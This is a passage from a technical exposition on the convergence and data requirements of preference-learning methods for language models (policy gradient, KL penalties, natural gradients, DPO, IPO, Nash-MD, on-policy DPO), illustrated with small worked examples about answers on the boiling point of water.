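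The same detour occurs with less extreme initial probabilities. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* compares a run that starts from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 with one that starts from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The first run is close to the optimum after 100 updates, but the second moves towards the second-best response and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

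Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* that if the best of *K* ≥ 3 responses starts with probability *x*, the number of updates grows at least as fast as $x^{-(K-1)}$ as *x* shrinks. In the example, that is a million squared, or a million to the ninth power with ten responses. They also show that the number can be reduced without changing the policy class, by sampling from an old copy of the policy for about 1/*x* gradient steps before refreshing the copy. Over those steps, the policy approaches the old one reweighted by reward. Each stage raises the odds of the best response by at least a fixed factor, so the total number of updates falls to the order of $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. The theorem assumes positive rewards and exact gradients, and Wang and colleagues leave open how much of the result holds for language models.

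In 2023, Li and colleagues published a separate exponential lower bound for sequential decision problems. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) cites this bound.

These slow cases give lower bounds for the table, and such bounds apply to a network no more safely than upper bounds do. In the earlier log-linear policy, *a* and *b* resemble each other, so half of every change to one carries over to the other. The first update now raises the logit of *b* by 0.017, which is 50,000 times as much as in the table, and raises its probability by 1.6%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the change to *a*, whose logit still rises twice as fast, so *b* falls further behind. If *b* resembled *c* instead, its logit would fall by the same amount.

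### What a penalty changes

A penalty on small probabilities can keep the policy away from the corners where gradients vanish. Agarwal and colleagues add a multiple of KL(uniform‖π), which grows without bound as any probability approaches zero. With this penalty, the number of updates needed is polynomial, growing with the squares of the number of states, the number of actions and the inverse of the permitted error.

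The RLHF penalty has the KL divergence the other way round, and it stays finite when a probability goes to zero. With a uniform reference policy it is the same as a bonus for entropy. Any other reference policy reduces to that case if one adds $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ to the reward of *y*. For such a bonus, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves linear convergence. Let ζ be the vector of differences between the current logits and the optimal ones, after removing their mean. In a table, one exact update gives

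$$\zeta_{t+1}=\Big(I-\eta\beta\big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi_t)-\pi_t\pi_t^\top\big)\Big)\zeta_t$$

and therefore shrinks ζ at least by the factor $1-\eta\beta\min_y\pi_t(y)$. This is a linear rate, but the smallest of *K* probabilities is at most 1/*K*. With a million responses the guaranteed improvement per update is at most one part in a million, times ηβ. Labbi and colleagues find that the corresponding constant for sequences of decisions is exponentially small in the parameters of the problem. They obtain polynomial guarantees by replacing the exponential in the softmax with a power function and using a matching penalty. Their policies are tables too, so the exponential is to blame for the slow rate, at least in the worst case.

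The penalty also changes the target, and for RLHF this may matter more than the rate. In the one-in-a-million example with β = 1, the optimal policy gives *b* a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, so there is almost nothing to learn about *b*. With β = 0.05, that probability rises to 0.55, and the small gradient is an obstacle again.

### Natural gradients

The natural gradient removes the factor π(*y*). It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the policy's distribution. For a table and one prompt this matrix is $F=\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top$. Since advantages average to zero under the policy, multiplying *F* by the vector of advantages gives π(*y*)*A*(*y*) in each entry, and that is the ordinary gradient. The natural gradient is therefore the vector of advantages itself, up to a constant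 that the softmax ignores. Adding η*A*(*y*) to each logit gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)\exp\big(\eta A_t(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_t(y')\exp\big(\eta A_t(y')\big)}$$

Each step with η = 1 multiplies the odds of *b* against *a* by $e^{2/3}\approx 1.95$, whatever the current probabilities are. If *b* starts at one in a million, it catches up with *a* after 20 steps.

The average reward cancels in this formula, so after *T* steps the policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(\eta T\,r(y))$. This is the KL-penalised optimum with $\pi_0$ as the reference policy and β = 1/(η*T*). In the tabular case, stopping natural gradient early and penalising departures from the starting policy therefore give the same policy.

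For a single decision and a uniform start, the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues bounds the shortfall after *T* steps by $(\log K)/(\eta T)+1/T$. With a learning rate of at least log *K*, this is at most 2/*T* for any number of responses. The proof also shows how a bad start weakens the bound, because KL(π\*‖π₀) replaces log *K*, where π\* is here the policy that always returns the best response. In the example, this divergence is the logarithm of a million, about 13.8.

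### The same guarantee with shared weights

The step above needs a change in the parameters that moves every logit by its own advantage. A table always has one. With shared weights, the natural gradient is the solution of a least-squares problem, in which one predicts the advantages from the gradients of the log-probabilities and uses the fitted coefficients as the update. Agarwal and colleagues extend their guarantee to this case for any policy whose log-probabilities are smooth in the weights. For a single decision and a uniform start, the shortfall of the best policy found in *T* steps, against any chosen comparison policy, is on average at most

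$$W\sqrt{\frac{2L\log K}{T}}+\sqrt{\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}}$$

- The first term is the cost of stopping after *T* steps. *W* caps the length of the update direction, and *L* measures how fast the gradient of a log-probability changes with the weights. The term shrinks like 1/√*T*, while the tabular bound shrinks like 1/*T*.
- $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}$ is the extra squared error from fitting the advantages to a finite sample instead of finding the best possible fit. More data reduces it. The factor κ translates an error measured on the training responses into one on the responses that the comparison policy favours.
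- $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}$ is the squared error that the best fit still makes on the comparison policy's responses. It is zero for a table, and no amount of data removes it in a class that cannot fit the advantages.

Even for a tabular policy, the factor κ restores much of the difficulty of learning a rare response. If the training responses come from the policy that gives *b* a probability of one in a million, and the comparison policy always returns *b*, then κ is about a million. Keeping the second term below 0.1 then requires a squared error below about 10⁻⁸. The dependence in the previous theorem was only logarithmic because every advantage was known exactly.

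The last term can also overstate the harm. For example, suppose a log-linear policy has logits *w*, −*w* and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c*. Under the uniform policy, the advantages are −1/9, 5/9 and −4/9, and the best fit with one coefficient predicts −1/3, 1/3 and 0. The error on *b* is 2/9, so this term adds 0.22 to the bound at the start. Yet the fitted update lowers *w*, and the probability of *b* approaches 1 as *w* falls towards minus infinity. A positive $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}$ means that the proof cannot guarantee the best reward, but training may still approach it.

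This guarantee is the most useful so far for judging a neural policy, because it specifies the quantities one would have to measure. It still assumes that these quantities stay bounded throughout training.

### When a perfectly accurate reward model teaches slowly

The discussion so far has taken the reward as given. People usually judge a fitted reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* argues that the variance of the rewards the model assigns to responses drawn from the policy also matters. In the tabular case, this is because the length of the gradient of expected reward is at most the standard deviation of the reward. The bound holds because each entry of the gradient is π(*y*)*A*(*y*), and π(*y*)² is never larger than π(*y*).

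The first theorem holds without the tabular assumption, for any policy that generates text token by token with a softmax over differentiable logits. This includes any ordinary language model. For any prompt, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least like the reward variance to the power −1/3, whether the increase is measured by the true reward or by the reward model. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the lower bound on this time is ten times higher, with constants that depend on the length of the responses, the KL penalty and how sensitive the logits are to the weights. The theorem uses the average variance over all training prompts because, with shared weights, gradients from other prompts also change the responses to the prompt in question. For a tabular policy, the variance for that prompt alone would be enough.

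The paper's two other main theorems assume a tabular policy. The first is that, for any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than some almost completely inaccurate one. The second is that which of two reward models works better can depend on the initial policy. Both theorems compare speeds, so proving them requires showing that training with the better reward model is fast. This takes an upper bound on training time, which is hard to obtain for general policies.

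The one-in-a-million policy illustrates the comparison. One reward model assigns rewards of 1 to *b*, 0.001 to *a* and 0 to *c*, which is the correct order. Another assigns 1 to *a*, 0 to *c* and −1 to *b*, which gets two of the three pairs wrong. With no penalty and a learning rate of 2/5, the inaccurate model raises the true expected reward by a modest 0.1 in about 8 updates, while the accurate model needs about 8,000. But the inaccurate model can never raise it beyond 1/3, while the accurate model eventually leads to *b*.

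Some training methods divide rewards by their spread among the sampled responses, which would remove most of the difference in this example. The general theorem and the tabular ones all assume exact gradients and infinitesimal steps. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters used sampled gradients, and in these, training on a reward model with higher variance could lead to better results than training on the true reward.

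### Self-play when no reward exists

When preferences run in a cycle, such as *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, there is no reward for a policy gradient to climb. Self-play methods look for a Nash equilibrium instead: a policy that no other policy beats, after KL penalties on both sides. With $P(y\succ\pi)$ for the probability that people prefer *y* to a response drawn from π, the equilibrium satisfies

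$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\big(P(y\succ\pi^*)/\beta\big)$$

This has the form of the RLHF optimum, except that π\* appears on both sides, so one has to find π\* by iteration. The obvious iteration, which is the multiplicative step from the natural gradient with the win rate against the current policy as the reward, can fail to converge. Suppose each preference in the cycle holds with probability 80% and the reference policy is uniform, so the equilibrium is also uniform. Near the equilibrium, each step with η = 1 and no penalty increases the policy's distance from it by about 1.5%, and the policy spirals outwards.

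Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed Nash-MD in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Its opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\exp\big(\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big)$$

Each step multiplies KL(π\*‖π_t) by 1 − ηβ and adds an error of order η². With a decreasing learning rate, the divergence after *T* steps is at most of order $1/(\beta^2T)$. This guarantee applies to the final policy, so there is no need to average the policies from all steps. But it assumes that the policy can be any distribution over a finite set of responses, because both formulas must be carried out exactly.

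Extragradient preference optimisation, which Zhou, Fazel and Du published in 2025, removes the remaining error by looking one step ahead. It computes a provisional policy from the win rates against the current one, returns to the current policy, and takes the real step with the win rates against the provisional policy:

$$\begin{aligned}\theta_{t+1/2}(y)&=(1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_t(y)+\eta\beta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)\\ \theta_{t+1}(y)&=(1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_t(y)+\eta\beta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\eta P(y\succ\pi_{t+1/2})\end{aligned}$$

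In the cyclic example without a penalty, the distance now shrinks by about 1.5% per step instead of growing. Zhou, Fazel and Du prove that a tabular softmax policy converges linearly to the penalised equilibrium with a constant learning rate, and polynomially to the equilibrium of the game without penalties.

Neither method can run in this form on a language model. Nash-MD's normalised mixture over complete texts is intractable to compute, so Munos, Valko and colleagues mix the two models' next-token distributions during generation. This produces a different distribution over texts. They also replace the exact maximisation with policy gradient steps.

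The extragradient method stays closer to its theory. In the tabular case, each of its two updates equals one gradient step on a version of the IPO loss, which compares the implicit reward gap between two responses with the gap between their win rates. This requires pairs drawn uniformly from all *n* responses and a learning rate of ηβ*n*/4, and both conditions fail the fourth question of the checklist. A network can minimise the same loss on pairs that a model generates, but its gradient step also changes other logits, so the proof no longer guarantees the linear convergence rate.

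## Response sets too large to list

The uniform-sampler theorem for DPO, like the extragradient method, requires pairs drawn uniformly from all responses and a learning rate that depends on the number of responses. Both requirements are easy to meet with three responses about boiling water. But GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible responses of exactly twenty tokens.

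### What a table costs at this size

In the uniform-sampler theorem of Shi and colleagues, each update multiplies the gradient of the average loss by 2*n*/β², where *n* is the number of responses. For twenty-token responses and β = 0.1, this multiplier is 2 × 10⁹⁶. With exact gradients the step is still moderate, because each logit's share of the averaged gradient shrinks like 1/*n*. But a single sampled comparison puts the whole gradient on two responses, so at the start of training the same multiplier would raise the preferred response's logit by *n*/β, or 10⁹⁵. A lower learning rate prevents this, but a uniformly drawn pair has about a 2/*n* chance of including any given response, so almost all responses would never receive an update of their own.

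The table also needs an enormous amount of data. Each comparison changes only two logits, so a million comparisons change the logits of at most two million responses. To determine every reward gap for one prompt, the comparisons must link all the responses to one another, directly or through a chain. That takes at least *n* − 1 different pairs, each judged many times. Even if leaving out gibberish reduced the options to ten tokens at each of 20 positions, 10²⁰ responses would remain.

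All of this applies to each prompt separately. A tabular policy's answers to "What is the boiling point of water?" still follow the reference policy no matter how long it trains on "At what temperature does water boil?"

### The same recursion with features

In an appendix, Shi and colleagues suggest a log-linear policy, with *d* features φ(*y*) per response, as a starting point for extending their results to large response sets. Suppose that the reward is linear in the same features, with weight vector *r*, and that the reference policy has weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The closed form for the optimum becomes

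$$\pi^*(y)\propto\exp\big(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\cdot\phi(y)\big)\exp\big(r\cdot\phi(y)/\beta\big)=\exp\big((\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+r/\beta)\cdot\phi(y)\big)$$

The optimum is therefore log-linear too, with weights $\theta^*=\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+r/\beta$. Training has to find *d* numbers, however many responses there are.

The convergence proof changes in one place. Let $e=r-\beta(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$ be the error in the reward weights, and let $z=\phi(y)-\phi(y')$ be the feature difference of a pair. The error in the pair's reward gap is then $e\cdot z$. If each pair again has a weight of 1/σ′, one gradient step on the average loss gives

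$$e_{t+1}=\big(I-\eta\beta^2M\big)e_t+\text{terms of order }|e_t|^2,\qquad M=\mathbb{E}\big[zz^\top\big]$$

The expectation is over the pairs the sampler draws, so *M* measures how much the compared responses differ in each direction of feature space.

A table is the special case with one indicator feature per response. With uniform draws, *M* has the eigenvalue 2/*n* in every direction that affects the policy, because the comparisons are spread over *n* responses. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so the curvature of the loss is at most β²/(2*n*), and the reciprocal of this limit is the multiplier 2*n*/β². If the features instead have length 1, average to zero and vary equally in all *d* dimensions, the eigenvalues are 2/*d* and the multiplier is 2*d*/β². With 4,096 features and β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 820,000, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁶ for the table.

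Real features rarely vary equally in all directions. When the eigenvalues of *M* differ, no single learning rate cancels the linear term for every direction. If the largest eigenvalue sets the learning rate, each update leaves a fraction $1-\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}$ of the error in the slowest direction. This is why the earlier log-linear policy with overlapping features converged only linearly. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of *M* would restore quadratic convergence, and the computation required would depend on *d* but not on *n*.

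Because prompts share weights, training on one prompt also affects responses to others. Suppose one feature marks whether a response states the conditions under which its figure holds. If people reward this in answers about the boiling point of water, training will also favour it in answers about the freezing point of seawater. That is an improvement only if people value the feature there too. If they do not, the true reward may not be linear in these features, and the optimum may lie outside the class.

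### Which directions the comparisons fix

Shi and colleagues suggest that a few responses are enough for learning the optimal weights if their features have full rank, meaning that they span all *d* dimensions. A small example shows that this condition is too weak. Let the first feature mark whether a response about boiling water mentions sea level, and the second whether it mentions mountains:

- "At 100 °C at sea level." has features (1, 0).
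- "At 100 °C, and lower in the mountains." has features (0, 1).
- Response *b*, "At 100 °C at sea level, and lower in the mountains.", has features (1, 1).

The first two feature vectors span the plane, but comparing these two responses shows only the difference between their rewards, which is the first weight minus the second. If people prefer the sea-level response 73% of the time, this difference is 1, so reward weights of (1, 0) and (3, 2) fit equally well, and more judgements of the same two responses would not distinguish them. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy over the three responses, the optimal probability of *b* is 0.42 under the first set of weights and 0.84 under the second.

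Gradient descent from the reference policy still gives *b* an implicit reward. It moves the weights only along (1, −1), so this reward is exactly halfway between those of the other two responses. The starting point and the choice of features determine this result, whatever people think of *b*.

The correct condition is that the feature differences between compared responses span all the feature differences between responses that the policy might return. Adding *a*, "At 100 °C.", with features (0, 0), satisfies this condition here. Comparing *a* with each of the one-detail responses determines both weights, so *b* receives the right reward although nobody has judged it. In general, *m* responses to one prompt have at most *m* − 1 independent differences, but comparisons on other prompts can supply missing directions. A table also has a missing direction, but it is harmless because moving along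 it adds the same constant to every logit.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, use feature differences throughout. They prove that gradient descent on the DPO loss of a log-linear policy converges linearly, but measure the distance to the optimum only along directions in which the compared responses' features differ. The policy's parameters could be arbitrarily far from the optimum in any other direction without affecting this distance.

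### How many comparisons the weights need

Nika and colleagues also compare the data requirements of DPO and two-stage RLHF. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences, a linear reward with $d_R$ features and a log-linear policy with $d_P$ features. For the optimum to belong to the policy class, the reference policy must be log-linear and every reward feature must be a linear combination of policy features. (The paper states the second condition in terms of column spaces, but the proof needs row spaces.) With *N* comparisons and exact optimisation, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the cost of the penalty itself, the shortfall in reward is of order

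$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{N}}\ \text{ for two-stage RLHF},\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta N}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

The DPO rate follows from the earlier identity that the shortfall on the penalised objective is β times a KL divergence. The fitted reward weights are off by about $\sqrt{d_P/N}$, and the policy weights by that amount divided by β. Near the optimum, the divergence grows with the square of the error in the policy weights, so the shortfall scales as $\beta\cdot d_P/(\beta^2N) = d_P/(\beta N)$. A small β therefore makes DPO need more data, while a large β keeps the policy from reaching high rewards. Nika and colleagues find the best compromise at β of order $\sqrt{d_P/N}$, where the DPO bound is of the same order.

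They read the two rates as an advantage for RLHF on small samples and for DPO on large ones, even when $d_R=d_P$. But if both methods use the same features and no limit on the size of the weights takes effect, they return the same policy, because dividing the fitted reward weights by β gives the change in weights that DPO would find. Any difference between the bounds must then come from the analysis. The methods do differ when the reward needs fewer features than the policy. If two features determine the reward but the policy has 4,096, then with 60,000 comparisons $\sqrt{d/N}$ is 0.006 for the reward model and 0.26 for DPO, although RLHF has this advantage only if we know which two features matter.

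Nika and colleagues justify the log-linear class partly with a lemma showing that the derivatives of the tabular DPO loss are unbounded. They differentiate with respect to probabilities, which puts a factor 1/π(*y*) in the gradient. With respect to logits, no entry of the gradient for one comparison exceeds β. A tabular softmax policy is therefore as smooth as a log-linear one, and the advantage of features is that they reduce the number of unknowns.

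### Coverage that improves during training

These bounds take the comparisons as given. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* asks how the cost changes if the model generates new responses as it learns. Its policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big)$$

where the feature vectors have length at most 1 and θ, which now measures the departure from the reference policy, has length at most *R*. The reference policy itself can be any distribution. The theory assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and an optimum within the class.

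Coverage here compares how much features vary under two policies. Let *V*(π) be the covariance of the features of responses drawn from π, computed for each prompt and averaged over prompts. The coverage of the optimum π* by a sampler π is the smallest number *C* for which $V(\pi^*)\preceq C\,V(\pi)$, meaning that the variance of the features in every direction is at most *C* times as large under π* as under π.

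The boiling-water responses show how far this can differ from coverage in a table. Suppose the reference policy gives *b* a probability of one in a million and splits the rest evenly between *a* and the two one-detail responses. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1.27 for each detail, the optimal policy gives about a third each to *b* and the one-detail responses, and almost nothing to *a*. The two features vary equally under both policies, so the coverage is about 1. In a table, only comparisons that include *b* help to estimate its reward, and the coverage is about 220,000.

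The guarantee uses *C*(*r*), the worst coverage among all policies whose weights lie within distance *r* of the optimal ones. *C*(*r*) is at most $e^{2r}$ but can be far larger than the reference policy's coverage, because some policies in that range return almost the same response every time. The paper also assumes that the features vary under the optimal policy by at least some λ > 0 in every direction, and that *C*(*r*) grows regularly with *r*. If *C*(*r*) does not grow regularly, the bound $e^{2r}$ can replace it.

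In each round of on-policy DPO, the current policy generates a batch of response pairs, people or a model judge them, and training refits the policy to this batch alone, with the original reference policy in the loss. If the weights start the round within distance $r_k$ of the optimum, the squared distance afterwards is at most of order $C(r_k)$ divided by the batch size. A smaller error improves coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. In the table, raising $b$ from one in a million to 1% lowers the coverage from 220,000 to just over 20. Once the batch size exceeds a multiple of $C(R)$, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

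For β of order 1/*R*, which keeps rewards bounded, the total number of comparisons needed to bring the weights within ε of the optimum is of order

$$\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ offline},\qquad \max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)\ \text{ on-policy}$$

The offline figure is a lower bound for any method that uses only pairs sampled from the reference policy. For *C*(*R*) = 10⁶ and *R* = 10, the formulas give these numbers, apart from constants and further logarithms:

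| Error ε | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁶ |
| 0.001 | 10¹² | 10⁸ |
| 0.0001 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁰ |

The paper calls the separation exponential because the factor multiplying the coverage is log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². For small errors, both totals still grow like 1/ε², and their ratio stays at *C*(*R*)/*R*², which is 10,000 in the example.

The proof of the offline lower bound uses a tabular case with a single prompt and one indicator feature per response. The optimum is nearly uniform, and the reference policy rarely returns most of the responses. The bound shows what can happen in the log-linear class, but offline learning may need much less data when features overlap across responses. The upper bound has large constants. Even if the features vary as evenly as possible, the batch size must be more than roughly 2,800*d*² times the coverage, or nearly 5 × 10¹⁰ times for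 4,096 features.

Both totals include only judgements, not the computation needed to generate responses. Sampling exactly from a policy in this class requires either summing over all responses or rejection sampling from the reference policy, which can take up to about $e^{2R}$ draws per accepted response. Language models avoid this sum by normalising one token at a time.

A second algorithm in the paper removes the dependence on coverage. It draws half of each batch from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, designed so that the comparisons measure every feature direction well. Two rounds of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are then enough, with the error measured by its effect on the optimal policy's responses. The size of the response set does not affect the number of comparisons, but it does affect the computation, because constructing the distribution requires a separate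 optimisation for every prompt, each with a maximum over all responses.

In experiments where a reward model judged the response pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% against GPT-4 Turbo. This rose to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3% after three passes over fixed data. These results agree with the theory but do not isolate the effect of coverage, because the on-policy run also received new judgements in every round.

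### What fixed features still leave out

*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* gives the most precise account of what the log-linear form provides. Its policy chooses one action at a time, as a language model chooses tokens, with logits θ·φ(*s*, *u*) for action *u* in state *s*. The gradient of a log-probability is then the action's features minus their average under the policy, and the second derivative is minus the feature covariance. If the features are bounded, so are both derivatives, regardless of the number of actions. The paper uses these formulas to derive limits on the curvature of the DPO loss and the variance of its gradient that grow linearly with the number of steps. Going from one token to twenty therefore multiplies the limits by 20, while the number of possible responses grows from 50,257 to about 10⁹⁴. The resulting guarantee is that the gradient becomes small, which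 is weaker than a guarantee of reaching the optimum.

A neural network has no fixed φ to put into these formulas. The nearest equivalent, the gradient of each logit with respect to the weights, changes during training. The matrix *M* changes with it, so one cannot check before training which directions the comparisons will determine. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* notes that an extension to transformers would need control of the second derivatives and of the Fisher information matrix. Its experiments with the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2 follow the predicted trends, but each of the five simulated users had only 120 preference pairs.

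Replacing *d* with the number of weights gives a bound too large to be useful. With 8 billion weights, β = 0.1 and 60,000 comparisons, the DPO rate $d_P/(\beta N)$ is about 1.3 million, although rewards in that theory lie between 0 and 1. With only 4,096 fixed features, the rate is still 0.68. A useful bound for a network would need a measure of how many directions the training data affect.

Fixed features also link average error to worst-case error, which learned features may not do. Two log-linear policies with similar weights give similar probabilities to every response, but two networks can agree closely on typical responses and still differ by a large factor on a rare one. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* extends its analysis to general function classes, for training on reward differences instead of yes-or-no judgements. It therefore has to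 assume a limit on how fast coverage worsens as the average error grows. It also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss, which is realistic for the convex loss of log-linear DPO but not for a network.

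## What the comparison data leave undetermined

Most possible responses never appear in a comparison, and the DPO loss has no term for them. Several well-known criticisms of DPO start from this gap. Like the convergence guarantees, these criticisms often rely on a tabular policy with two or three responses, so they need a further argument to show that a language model would fail in the same way.

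### Low loss and the path of training

Suppose that people compare only two responses about boiling water and always prefer the more detailed *b* to *a*. Nobody judges *c*, the false answer. With a uniform reference policy, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities that the policy gives *a* and *b*. With β = 1, a policy that gives *b* 1%, *a* 10⁻¹² and *c* the remaining 99% has a loss of about 10⁻¹⁰. A policy that gives *a* 10⁻¹⁰ and *b* almost all the rest has about the same loss. The loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to its lower limit of zero while the policy nearly always returns *c*, the false answer.

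Gradient descent on a table instead makes the probability of *b* tend to 1. Each step raises the logit of *b*, lowers that of *a* by the same amount and leaves that of *c* unchanged. The probability of *c* still falls, because the softmax denominator grows. From the uniform policy, with a learning rate of 1, the probability of *b* is 93% after 100 steps and 99.3% after 10,000.

Some policy with almost minimal loss can therefore return *c* even when training does not produce a policy that returns *c*, as in this table.

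The training claim also depends on the reference policy and on when training stops. Suppose the reference policy gives *b* a probability of one in a million and splits the rest evenly between *a* and *c*. With β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, the probability of *c* rises to 99.7% after about 200 steps, although its logit has not changed. Training has reduced the probability of *a*, and *b* is still too unlikely to gain much of what *a* lost. *b* overtakes *c* only after about 770 steps.

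### The same update with shared weights

In a network, training on *a* and *b* usually moves the logit of *c* as well. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a log-linear policy and three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). People compare only the first two. If they prefer the middle response, DPO moves the weights along (−½, ½), which lowers the first response's logit, leaves the middle one's unchanged and raises the third's. From a uniform start, probability therefore moves from both compared responses to the unseen one.

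With reward weights of (1, 10), the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, so the third response is best and the policy has generalised correctly. (The paper prints the weights as (10, 1), which would make the first response best, but its argument only works with (1, 10).) But the update would be the same if the third response were a false answer that shared the feature people liked. And if people always prefer the middle response, the probability of the third tends to 1, so training does arrive at the kind of policy that gradient descent avoided in the tabular case.

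A counterexample in which a bad policy minimises the loss applies to a language model only if the model can represent something close to that policy and training from the reference policy comes near it in a realistic number of steps. A reassuring result about tabular training also needs further support before it applies to a language model, because it relies on the logits of unseen responses not changing.

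### Preferences that look unanimous

The overfitting argument of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concerns responses that people have compared. If people prefer one response to another with probability 1, the Bradley–Terry model can match this only with an infinite reward gap. The closed-form policy then gives the rejected response zero probability for any β.

Few preferences are unanimous, but small samples often make them look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer a response, three independent judgements all favour it 51% of the time. With one judgement per pair, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF is less affected because its regularised reward models underfit such data, so their rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect.

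IPO, an alternative to DPO, keeps the KL penalty effective because preference probabilities, unlike log-odds, cannot exceed 1. Suppose there are two responses, one is always preferred, and the sampler and reference policy are both uniform. The IPO optimum then gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.993 for β = 0.1. The DPO optimum gives it a probability of 1 in both cases.

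The argument is about the limit of training, which DPO can take a very large number of steps to approach. With two responses, a learning rate of 0.01 and 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent, the probability of the preferred response reaches 99.5% for β = 1 but only 73% for β = 10. Reaching 99.5% with β = 10 would take about 4 × 10²² steps. In this example, β therefore strongly affects how close DPO is to the limit when training stops, though it doesn't change the limit itself. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used Adam in their simulations, which partly compensates for shrinking gradients and so gets closer to the limit. They also mention early stopping as a way to curb the overfitting.

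Song and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with DPO for five passes over a data set of summaries. The excess passes drove the policy away from the reference policy, although DPO nominally penalises such departures. This result fits the argument but does not show that unanimous labels were the cause.

### The response that the reference policy never returns

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) return to unseen responses in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a policy gradient method often used for the second stage of RLHF. They prove that every policy two-stage RLHF can produce with exact optimisation also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot produce some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

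The proof of the second part uses three responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the data consist of one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. RLHF cannot return this policy, because the closed-form RLHF solution scales each response's reference probability, which is zero for the third.

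The example depends on the reference policy giving the third response zero probability. A softmax language model gives every response a positive probability. With such a model as the reference, every policy with positive probabilities is the RLHF optimum for some reward function, and the single comparison constrains the third response's reward no more than it constrains its probability. An unrestricted reward model therefore leaves that probability as undetermined as DPO does. The example also doesn't describe training, because in a table that starts from this reference policy, the third logit is minus infinity and stays there.

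Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that the data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave uncovered responses too much reward, but the KL penalty on PPO's own samples kept their probabilities low. Because these networks were trained with shared weights, the result bears more directly on real models than the theorem does. The probability DPO reached, 0.23, is also much lower than 0.9.

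The experiments with language models showed larger differences. On a safety data set, Llama 2 7B gave safe responses 55.4% of the time after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. DPO reached 71.8% when the starting model was first fine-tuned on safe responses from the same data. On competitive programming problems from CodeContests, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO, it solved none and wrote many meaningless snippets of code.

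Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's difficulties to a mismatch between the model's outputs and the comparison data, and the gain from extra fine-tuning supports this explanation. But safety and pass rates are not enough to determine whether the missing comparisons, the shared weights or something else moved the probability. The results also depend on how well PPO is implemented. On introductory problems from APPS, another programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO lowered the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Adding normalised advantages, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%.

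### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues look for a separation that does not depend on unanimous preferences or badly fitted rewards. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded rewards, and an implicit reward with a mean squared error of at most ε on responses drawn from the reference policy. The methods differ in the coverage they need.

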